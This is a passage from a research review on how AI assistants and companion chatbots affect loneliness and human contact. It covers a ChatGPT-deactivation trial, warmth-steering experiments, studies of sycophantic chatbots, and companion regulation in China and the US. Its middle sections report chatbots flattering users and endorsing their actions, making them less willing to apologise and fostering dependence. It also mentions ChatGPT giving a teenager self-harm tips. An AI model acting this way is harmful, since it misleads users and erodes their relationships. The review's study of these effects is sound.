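To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Of 7,900 people screened, 1,250 qualified. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They balanced the groups by how heavily people used ChatGPT and the age of their accounts.

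A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, which made it harder for participants to switch to a rival, as people who left Instagram had switched to other apps. The extension also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from their phones. It couldn't detect other chatbots on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report using them. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break completely.

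All participants could earn $22.25 for answering surveys, plus a bonus for keeping to the break. The bonus was paid at the same weekly rate in both groups, which came to $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Participants answered five longer surveys on loneliness, mood and wellbeing, and 11 short daily surveys on their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

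Dolan explains that the researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break from AI, rather than no break, to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep dropout rates similar across the groups. People who give up ChatGPT for a day may well assume they are in the group the researchers care about. A single day is also unlikely to change how lonely they feel two weeks later.

### Less loneliness but no better mood

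Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also interacted with more people in person (a standardised effect of 0.18). The time they spent working didn't clearly change.

The result for time spent socialising is less certain. Averaged over the two weeks, the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the break had no effect). However, the gap between the groups widened significantly as the break went on. The abstract's claim that the break significantly increased socialising time is true only of this widening. A slow start would make sense if people needed a few days to get used to asking each other for things again.

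Participants' emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't clearly improve. Leaving Facebook had almost the opposite effect, slightly improving mood without a similar improvement in loneliness. Perhaps a feed mostly affects how people feel while scrolling, whereas an assistant affects whom they talk to.

Two weeks after it ended, people who had taken the longer break were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also felt more competent and more in control of their choices, although neither difference had been clear at the end of the break. Among the 172 who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use was still lower than before the break. The follow-up may therefore show the effect of continuing to use AI less, rather than a benefit that would last if people returned to their earlier usage.

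### Asking for help as a form of contact

Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinner might otherwise call their mother for a recipe, and the two might go on to talk about other things. Zhao and colleagues suggest that requests like this help to maintain relationships, so a tool that answers them can displace human contact even if nobody thinks of it as a companion.

A one-minute exchange with ChatGPT could replace a ten-minute call, so small amounts of practical use could reduce human contact more than a long evening spent with an AI companion mostly in place of television.

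Only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues during the break. If 7.7% of the group had produced the whole average effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is far too much to expect from conversations like these. Either many more people asked for help without mentioning it, or something else also made people less lonely.

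Most answers were more general. About 41.5% described a better social life, 42.3% little or no change and 8.8% a worse one. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* mentions that some participants felt less distracted or more present in conversations. An exploratory analysis suggested that changes in socialising, and in how satisfied people were with it, could explain part of the fall in loneliness. But the researchers randomly assigned only the break, so people may have become more sociable because they felt less lonely.

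The block also removed whatever companionship participants had been getting from AI. About four-fifths had used it socially at least once, so losing those conversations might have contributed to the result, even though they made up very little of the chat history.

### Evidence from colleagues and classmates

Other research makes it more plausible that practical help from AI displaces human contact. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks for a presentation due that day, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The workers then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their average score was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when they imagined using AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. It was smaller, and could have been due to chance, for seeking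 reassurance about their work and for looking up facts.

The workers were about 0.31 points more willing to involve a colleague when they used the AI in a shared workspace than when they used it privately. Some said that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background and could tell that they had tried. The workers were reporting intentions, though, and Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it.

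For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues had ten frequent users in South Korea, some of them students, give up AI for four working days and keep a diary. Participants felt they were burdening people by asking for help. One was afraid of seeming like a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Even so, the break led participants to turn to other people, and two found them more helpful than the AI.

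In the same diaries, participants reported that during the break they put tasks off, accepted lower standards or worked overtime, although they also felt that the work they did finish was more their own. Working hours didn't change in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but people there may likewise have done some work badly or not at all. A full account of the opportunity cost would weigh these losses against the extra contact.

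The person who would have answered the question is affected too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about using it at work. One said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Others were glad not to take up a colleague's time, and about half said they worked with their teams much as before. Being asked for help can be an interruption as well as a pleasure, so the externality could be positive or negative.

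### Could the trial have produced the result by itself?

Participants in the two-week group knew they had given up AI, and they had agreed to do it for money. They may have noticed conversations more, or enjoyed telling friends about the experiment. The one-day break only partly solves this problem, because the two groups had very different experiences and bonuses. But if people had simply been giving cheerful answers, their reported mood and wellbeing should have improved too.

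Dropout is another concern, because the one-day break didn't keep it equal between the groups. About 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn much more by staying. If the one-day group had lost only 14%, it would have kept about 37 more people. Their absence could explain the whole effect only if they would have finished about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those in their group who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make the result statistically non-significant.

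Zhao and colleagues used participants' other answers to account for missing ones. This works if the people who dropped out resembled those who gave similar answers and stayed. It would fail if, for example, people in the one-day group left because their social lives had suddenly become busier.

The effect is also small for a trial of this size. The researchers designed it to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. The true effect on loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. After registering their plans, they also changed their main analysis to use every survey instead of just the first and last. An analysis much closer to the original plan gave a similar estimate, which is reassuring about the change.

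OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favor its product. The trial is good evidence that giving up AI assistants can slightly increase human contact, but weaker evidence about why.

### Older accounts and heavier use

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among people who used ChatGPT more each day. If ChatGPT reduced contact with other people mainly by taking up time, heavy users should have gained the most from a break, because they got the most time back.

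The result makes more sense if what matters is which requests people no longer make to each other. A programmer who spends three hours a day fixing code with ChatGPT may never have asked anyone for help with it, while someone who uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day may have stopped asking a sister for advice. These habits probably develop over months, as people learn what ChatGPT can do and their friends get used to not hearing from them.

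But early adopters may differ from people who signed up recently. They might work in offices where colleagues are easier to ask, or be better at contacting people when they need to. Random assignment makes the effect of the break credible among people with old accounts, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign account age. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether a break would affect occasional users less.

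### Taking AI away and handing it out

Taking AI away from established users can reveal slow effects that don't show up in trials with new users. Zhao and colleagues add that this approach is practical because people who have never used AI are becoming hard to find. Those who remain may also be unusual, so results from a trial limited to them may apply poorly to everyone else.

Removing AI doesn't simply reverse the effect of introducing it, though. A colleague who has stopped expecting questions may not become a friend again within two weeks, so a short break could understate what the user has lost. It could also overstate the loss, because participants in Oh and colleagues' study found ordinary web searches surprisingly hard after getting used to ChatGPT. A user who is out of practice might ring their mother for a recipe that they might have found on Google if they had never used AI.

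Fréget and colleagues found more loneliness when they gave people in the French trial more AI, and Zhao and colleagues found less when they took it away. The two results support each other only loosely, because the French participants had to hold personal conversations with the AI, while Zhao's American participants mostly gave up help with tasks.

One person's break from ChatGPT also doesn't change other people's habits. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at North American universities, 13 of whom said that AI now often came between them and the classmates they asked for help. One had never used it, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. A student who said she was struggling might be told to ask ChatGPT. Someone who gives up AI on their own may therefore find fewer people willing to help than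 if their friends gave it up too.

Researchers could test this by giving whole teams a break, but nearly everyone on each team would need to take part. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Even among workers with an above-average share of close colleagues using Copilot, only 37% of those colleagues had access to it. The researchers warned that this might be too few to reveal any effect on teams.

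### A similar trial with companion-app users

Paying half of a companion app's regular users to stop for several weeks would show what their time with it replaces. Unlike the Character.AI surveys, such a trial would choose at random who stopped, and it could measure how much users saw other people beforehand. The result could differ from the one for ChatGPT in either direction. A companion may replace long conversations with friends, so its users could have more contact to regain. But users with nobody to call may just watch more television.

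The trial would need one group that gave up only the companion app and another that gave up all AI assistants, in case people replaced the app with ChatGPT. It would also need to be large, because a simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, although repeated surveys would reduce that number.

The people most attached to a companion would probably refuse $40 a week to stop using it. Offering different amounts at random would show whether people who require more money respond differently to stopping, though not how those who would refuse any amount would respond. Some users also rely on a companion when they feel suicidal, and researchers couldn't responsibly take it away to see whom they called instead. The trial would have to exclude them, so it could miss both the people companions help most and some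 of those who have the least contact with anyone else.

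## Experiments with warmer and more flattering AI

A company that runs a chatbot can make it friendlier or cooler, and more flattering or more critical. These choices may affect users' relationships as much as the time they spend chatting does. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people, and later experiments varied how readily a chatbot agreed with them. Nearly all of these experiments compare versions of a chatbot, so they can show the effects of a design but not what people would gain if they stopped using chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* measured that gain.

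### How to adjust a chatbot's warmth

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that makes a model "relationship-seeking", meaning it jokes, professes feelings, claims to have had personal experiences and shows interest in the user. They generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and used them to train a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

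In the trials, they applied the vector to one layer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta:

new activations = original activations + (λ × steering vector)

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The researchers also used +0.5 and −0.5.

Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could then have asked it to stop. In tests, such requests changed the warmth of models following written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. Steering had little effect on scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so participants were probably not reacting to a less capable chatbot.

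### An early lead that shrank

In the main trial, in spring 2025, researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was, whether the person discussed personal matters or government policy with it, and whether it remembered earlier conversations. After each chat, participants rated it on scales from 0 to 100.

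In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by just under 0.2 points a session for the warm versions and rose by just under 0.2 for the cold ones. People never rated the warm versions as clearly more helpful.

The warm versions were still ahead of the cold ones at the end. If both trends had continued linearly, the cold versions would have caught up after about 12 more sessions. But novelty often wears off fastest at the start, so the warm versions might have kept a small lead for much longer.

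### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette she barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

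People who used a warm version rated this sadness 6 points higher out of 100. The sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. By the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot, and its warmth had no clear effect on their intentions a month later.

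Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. That could explain why sadness rose in every group, but not why it was higher throughout the study with warm versions of the chatbot. Sadness also rose faster with warm versions, but this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The researchers also tested attachment without relying on ratings. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people earned nothing extra for the time they spent saying goodbye, but 44% still did so. The odds were twice as high as among people who had had only one session, so ordinary politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, warm versions as a group didn't get clearly more goodbyes than cold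 ones. People also said goodbye to the coldest version fairly often, and about 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version of the AI instead of policy with a cold one. But they classified people only by whether each trend went up or down. Someone who became only slightly sadder at parting and slightly less engaged would count, so 23% is not an estimate of how many people would become addicted.

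Sadness at parting is one of four signs that psychologists use to recognise attachment. An article from Harvard lists the others as wanting to stay close, seeking comfort under stress, and feeling secure enough to explore the world independently. It describes De Freitas' argument that users of AI companions show all four. The sense of security, which Kirk and colleagues didn't measure, matters most for human contact because it may make it easier to go out and meet people.

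Some users form much stronger attachments than a month of short paid chats is likely to produce. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites reports of "genuine grief" after companies removed a companion's affectionate behaviour or started charging for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Laestadius and colleagues' analysis of 582 posts about mental health by Replika users. Some users treated the chatbot as though it had needs they were obliged to meet, and occasionally put those needs before their own. They were giving the chatbot care as well as time, as pet owners do, but no animal benefited from it.

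### Why moderate warmth had the strongest pull

People found the +0.5 setting most appealing, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. They liked the warmest version less, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes or invents a past is off-putting. A company that wanted people to keep coming back would therefore have good reason to stop well short of maximum warmth.

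General-purpose assistants were already close to the most attractive setting, 0.5. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model set to 0.28. Warmth was rising by almost one point a year on their ten-point scale, and moving from 0.28 to 0.5 adds only about half a point. If that trend continued, general-purpose assistants would be as warm as the most attractive setting within about a year, even if nobody sold them as companions.

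Memory mattered much less than warmth. People noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this had no clear effect on how much they liked it and made them see it as only slightly more like a friend. Warmth moved them 14 points along a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". It also made them about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. This gives some experimental support to Suleyman's worry about AI that seems conscious, although most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious.

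### No sign of lasting benefit

People felt slightly better right after a chat with a warm version than with a cold one, but this advantage also faded. After four weeks, there was no clear difference in emotional health or social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connectedness. The estimated benefit to social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.10, so any benefit was probably small. But because the score combines both measures, a drop in loneliness could hide a fall in contact.

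The conversation topic made more difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. This fits Fang and colleagues' result for personal topics.

To see whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. The policy group's emotional health was better than that of the single-session group by about 0.09 standard deviations, while the personal group's was about the same. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but had an opportunity cost, because people missed the benefit of talking about something else.

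This is a sensible use of the idea, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial, so the two samples may have differed in ways that affected their health. The alternative in the study was another conversation with the same chatbot, whereas a person who tells a chatbot about her divorce is more likely to be giving up a talk with a friend than a debate about housing policy.

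### From warmth to flattery

Warm chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, affirming a user's views whether or not those views merit it. As Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a similar link. In that study, a model rewrote replies to sound warmer while keeping the facts the same, and training on the warm replies still made models more sycophantic. People in the trial may therefore have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them.

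A chatbot's agreement with its user can harm people outside the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

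Much of this loss falls on the person who would have received the apology. A sister waiting for a call after an argument may never learn that a chatbot advised against calling her. The experiment measured only intentions, though, and some of them might have changed later.

Users rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

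In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues had people read about conflicts in which most human judges had blamed the narrator. Some participants saw a reply that supported the narrator and others saw one that agreed with the judges. The effects were larger than in the live conversations, but part of the difference could come from the criticism in the second reply rather than the flattery in the first.

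### When a friend seems like more effort

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever view the user held, with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, so the comparison should mostly separate the effect of agreement from that of warmth. The five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

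People in the first study said they wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second study, people felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more understanding (a standardised effect of 0.54) and more recognition (0.73) than the neutral one, but no more information. Flattery therefore makes a chatbot a closer substitute for a friend, which should make displacement more likely.

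In the third study, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally ask about it. After discussing the problem with one of the chatbots, they predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26), an effect that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Both effects were larger when the person they named was a friend or relative than when it was a partner.

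Either effect could reduce human contact, but the researchers didn't check whether people later talked to the person they had named. Feeling that a subject is closed can also be good for a friendship, if two friends then spend the evening on something more enjoyable than the same complaint about a boss.

### Less satisfaction from the same hours

The fourth study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had no AI conversations, while the others had 12 with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about decisions such as whether to end a friendship. People who used the sycophantic chatbot came closer to treating it as equal to friends and family for advice than those who used the neutral one, with a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.

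They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Yet the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

A time diary would not show this cost. Suppose a woman spends ten hours a week with friends both before and after she starts using a flattering chatbot, but enjoys each hour 3% less afterward. She loses as much enjoyment as if she had spent 18 fewer minutes with them each week. Her friends could also enjoy the time less if she became less patient with them, but the researchers surveyed only the users.

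The sycophantic chatbot seems to have raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Both groups felt about equally understood by the people in their lives, so their friends probably hadn't become worse listeners. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But they randomly assigned only the chatbot, so something else that changed along with the gap could be responsible.

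Alternatively, people may have complained about their friends to a chatbot that took their side, and so thought worse of those friends. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This conflicts slightly with Cheng and colleagues' results, although people can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person more.

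The lower satisfaction is still a fairly fragile result. The researchers had registered the measure in advance, but as an exploratory one. They chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement would matter. Flattery about a minor decision, such as which sofa to buy, would presumably have less effect. The comparison with the neutral chatbot can't show whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral advice made them more satisfied. The people without AI could have helped to settle this, but they completed only the first and last surveys, while the others also answered questions every week.

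Three weeks may also be too short for lower satisfaction to affect how people spend their time. Someone who finds dinner with friends a little disappointing will probably still go next week, because it is already in the calendar, but may be slower to arrange the one after that. If so, enjoyment would fall first, and a diary would show less contact only months later. It is equally possible that people would get used to the flattery and stop comparing their friends with it.

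The two sets of experiments gave conflicting evidence on which is more likely. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the weeks, while those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood by theirs, especially the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues used a different measure, which also included feeling connected to the chatbot. Half of their participants discussed policy, which tells a chatbot less about a person. Both teams used models released in 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

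### What people choose and what is good for them

In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

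People's choices are a good guide to what benefits them only if they know roughly what they are choosing. Participants had exchanged three rounds of messages with each chatbot, so they couldn't have known how it might affect them over several weeks. Even regular users might not connect a dull evening with friends to a pleasant chat the day before.

First impressions were also misleading in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the warm versions' lead was almost three times as large at the start as at the end. Companies that train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations will tend to make them warmer than users would want after a month.

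These results don't prove that the 54.6% chose badly. Feeling understood is valuable, and someone might reasonably accept slightly less satisfying time with other people in return. The three-week study had different participants, so the people who prefer flattery may not be the ones whose friendships suffer from it. Nearly half of those given the choice picked one of the other two chatbots, even though flattery is pleasant and they had nothing at stake.

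### How one conversation changes the next choice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other. The AI got higher ratings than the stranger for empathy and enjoyment only from people who had wanted an AI. Another AI scored its replies as about equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it. Trials that assign a chatbot to everyone may therefore underestimate its appeal to the people who would seek one out.

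After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This happened whatever their original preference. Shi and colleagues also used data from Fang and colleagues' 28-day trial and found that preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. If people's choices depend this much on what they tried last, growing demand for AI companions is weak evidence that users are better off.

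Participants also expected a human listener to be much more judgemental than an AI, but those who then talked to a stranger found that person less judgemental than they had expected, by about one standard deviation. People who had asked for a human did get less emotional support than they had hoped for. But someone who confides in a chatbot for fear of being judged misses a chance to learn that the fear is exaggerated.

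## Legal limits on companion services

China, California and New York have all regulated AI companions since May 2025. A rule can limit the time people spend with a companion, correct mistaken beliefs about it, bring in human help during a crisis, or restrict what companies design it to do. Of the three, only China forbids companies from setting out to replace human contact.

### China's ban on replacing social interaction

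The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government departments issued their *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services* (2026) in April, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Under Article 10, companies must not make replacing social interaction a goal of their service. Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

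Both bans will be hard to enforce. A company is unlikely to write down that it wants to replace its users' friends, but it may well aim for longer conversations, which could have the same effect. Article 8 also seems to require that flattery lead to dependence and that dependence damage relationships, so a companion that filled a user's evenings without flattering him might not break it. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, says in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that regulators still need to turn such principles into auditable design requirements.

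The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and teaching tools are exempt only if they don't provide such interaction. Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba told users that they would remove tools for creating personalised companions from their chatbots, Doubao (the most widely used in China) and Qwen, according to Quartz (2026). The rules don't ban these tools for adults, so the companies may have found it easier to drop them than to comply.

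Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send the authorities a safety assessment that covers how long people use the service. This won't show regulators what people gave up to spend that time. The power to shut a service down is a much bigger threat than the fines, which go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health.

### What changed after the draft

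The regulator's draft, published in December 2025, would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives. The final rules dropped this ban and instead require companies to guide older people towards healthy use and warn them of risks. They also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people.

The dropped ban was the provision most relevant to the fear that relatives will visit less when a parent has a machine for company. A chatbot that imitates a son could make his calls seem less necessary, but it could also comfort a woman whose son has died or never calls. The ban would have prohibited both uses.

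The final rules are stricter for children than the draft, which allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. They ban virtual relatives and romantic partners for all minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Companies must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let parents see a summary of their child's use.

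In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise how the rules identify vulnerable people and want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. This makes sense if the concern is AI companions displacing human care, because a recently widowed man of 50 may have far less company than most pensioners, yet he gets none of the special protections for older users.

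### Two definitions of a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. A general-purpose assistant could easily meet this definition, because the definition depends mostly on what a system can do.

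New York's first law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue, and a system must do all three to be covered. The law also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

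That exemption could exclude most AI companionship from the law. In Kirk and colleagues' UK survey, people who used AI for company or emotional support mostly used general-purpose assistants. If New Yorkers are similar, a law that depends on how a company markets its chatbot will miss many of the conversations it was meant to cover.

| Rules | Who gets reminders | When | What they mention | Penalties |
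|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | Time spent | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |
| California, 2025 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Taking a break, and that the chatbot isn't human | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, 2025 | All users | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours | That the user isn't talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |

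Lawyers disagree about which users China's two-hour reminder covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. In the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the reminder covers everyone, and only a separate pop-up about AI-generated content depends on those signs.

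California also requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports will be of very little use for measuring opportunity cost, because companies don't have to include how long people spend with companions.

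### Bringing in another person

Both American laws require companions to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, such as a hotline. China requires companies to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is clearly in danger. These duties can directly increase human contact when it may matter most.

China's approach involves someone the user knows, who may still be there the following week. But some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know, and they may say less if it could alert a relative. A hotline deters them less, although the person who answers is a stranger.

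### Stricter rules for minors

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, dismissed California's 2025 law as "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*). But he called New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, the country's strongest AI safety bill for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

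California strengthened its rules in September with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. The law requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to a California State Senate press release, it also requires default settings that turn off notifications, limit usage time and restrict the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings.

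Turning off notifications could reduce use without interrupting a conversation, because a teenager at dinner would get no message prompting her to reopen the app. There is less evidence for limiting memory. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no clear effect on how much people liked the chatbot, though the participants were adults.

New York's second law, Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers almost any chatbot that holds a conversation. It bars companies from offering minors 12 kinds of feature. For example, chatbots may not flatter children, encourage them to self-isolate or imply a personal relationship with them. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

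The ban on flattery has the best experimental support. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used one were less satisfied with their time with others. But both studies were of adults, and the law doesn't define flattery. Levy quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that praises a good essay may be flattering the writer or just giving accurate feedback.

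The ban on encouraging isolation covers only what a chatbot says, so a companion that never suggests staying at home could still take up every evening of a girl's week.

Another provision bars chatbots from using personal matters that a child mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, which could reduce the contact with other people that companions lead to. If a shy boy plans with a chatbot to ask a classmate to lunch, the chatbot can't ask him the next day how it went. The rule protects him from a machine that seems to know him, but it also removes one way the chatbot could help him follow through.

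### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than these laws. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still use its characters to make things such as stories and videos.

No study seems to have established what those teenagers did instead. Like people who left Facebook or Instagram, many may have moved to another app. Some may have missed a character they were attached to, at least for a while.

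Researchers could have learned a lot by comparing users just under 18 with those just over, before and after the change. The two groups should be similar apart from their access to open-ended chat. Teenagers who lied about their age would blur the comparison, and the results would apply mainly to 17-year-olds, but they would still be better evidence than a survey of people who chose to quit.

### Federal and European rules

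American states have moved first because Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Levy notes. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks of chatbots for children. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which could cover a companion that pressures users to cut off their friends. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without a parent's consent.

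### Whether reminders change behaviour

Many users will never see a reminder about a long session, since even the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey averaged less than an hour a day. The California and New York laws don't define a "continuing" interaction, so someone who has four separate one-hour conversations with a companion in a day might not get a three-hour reminder.

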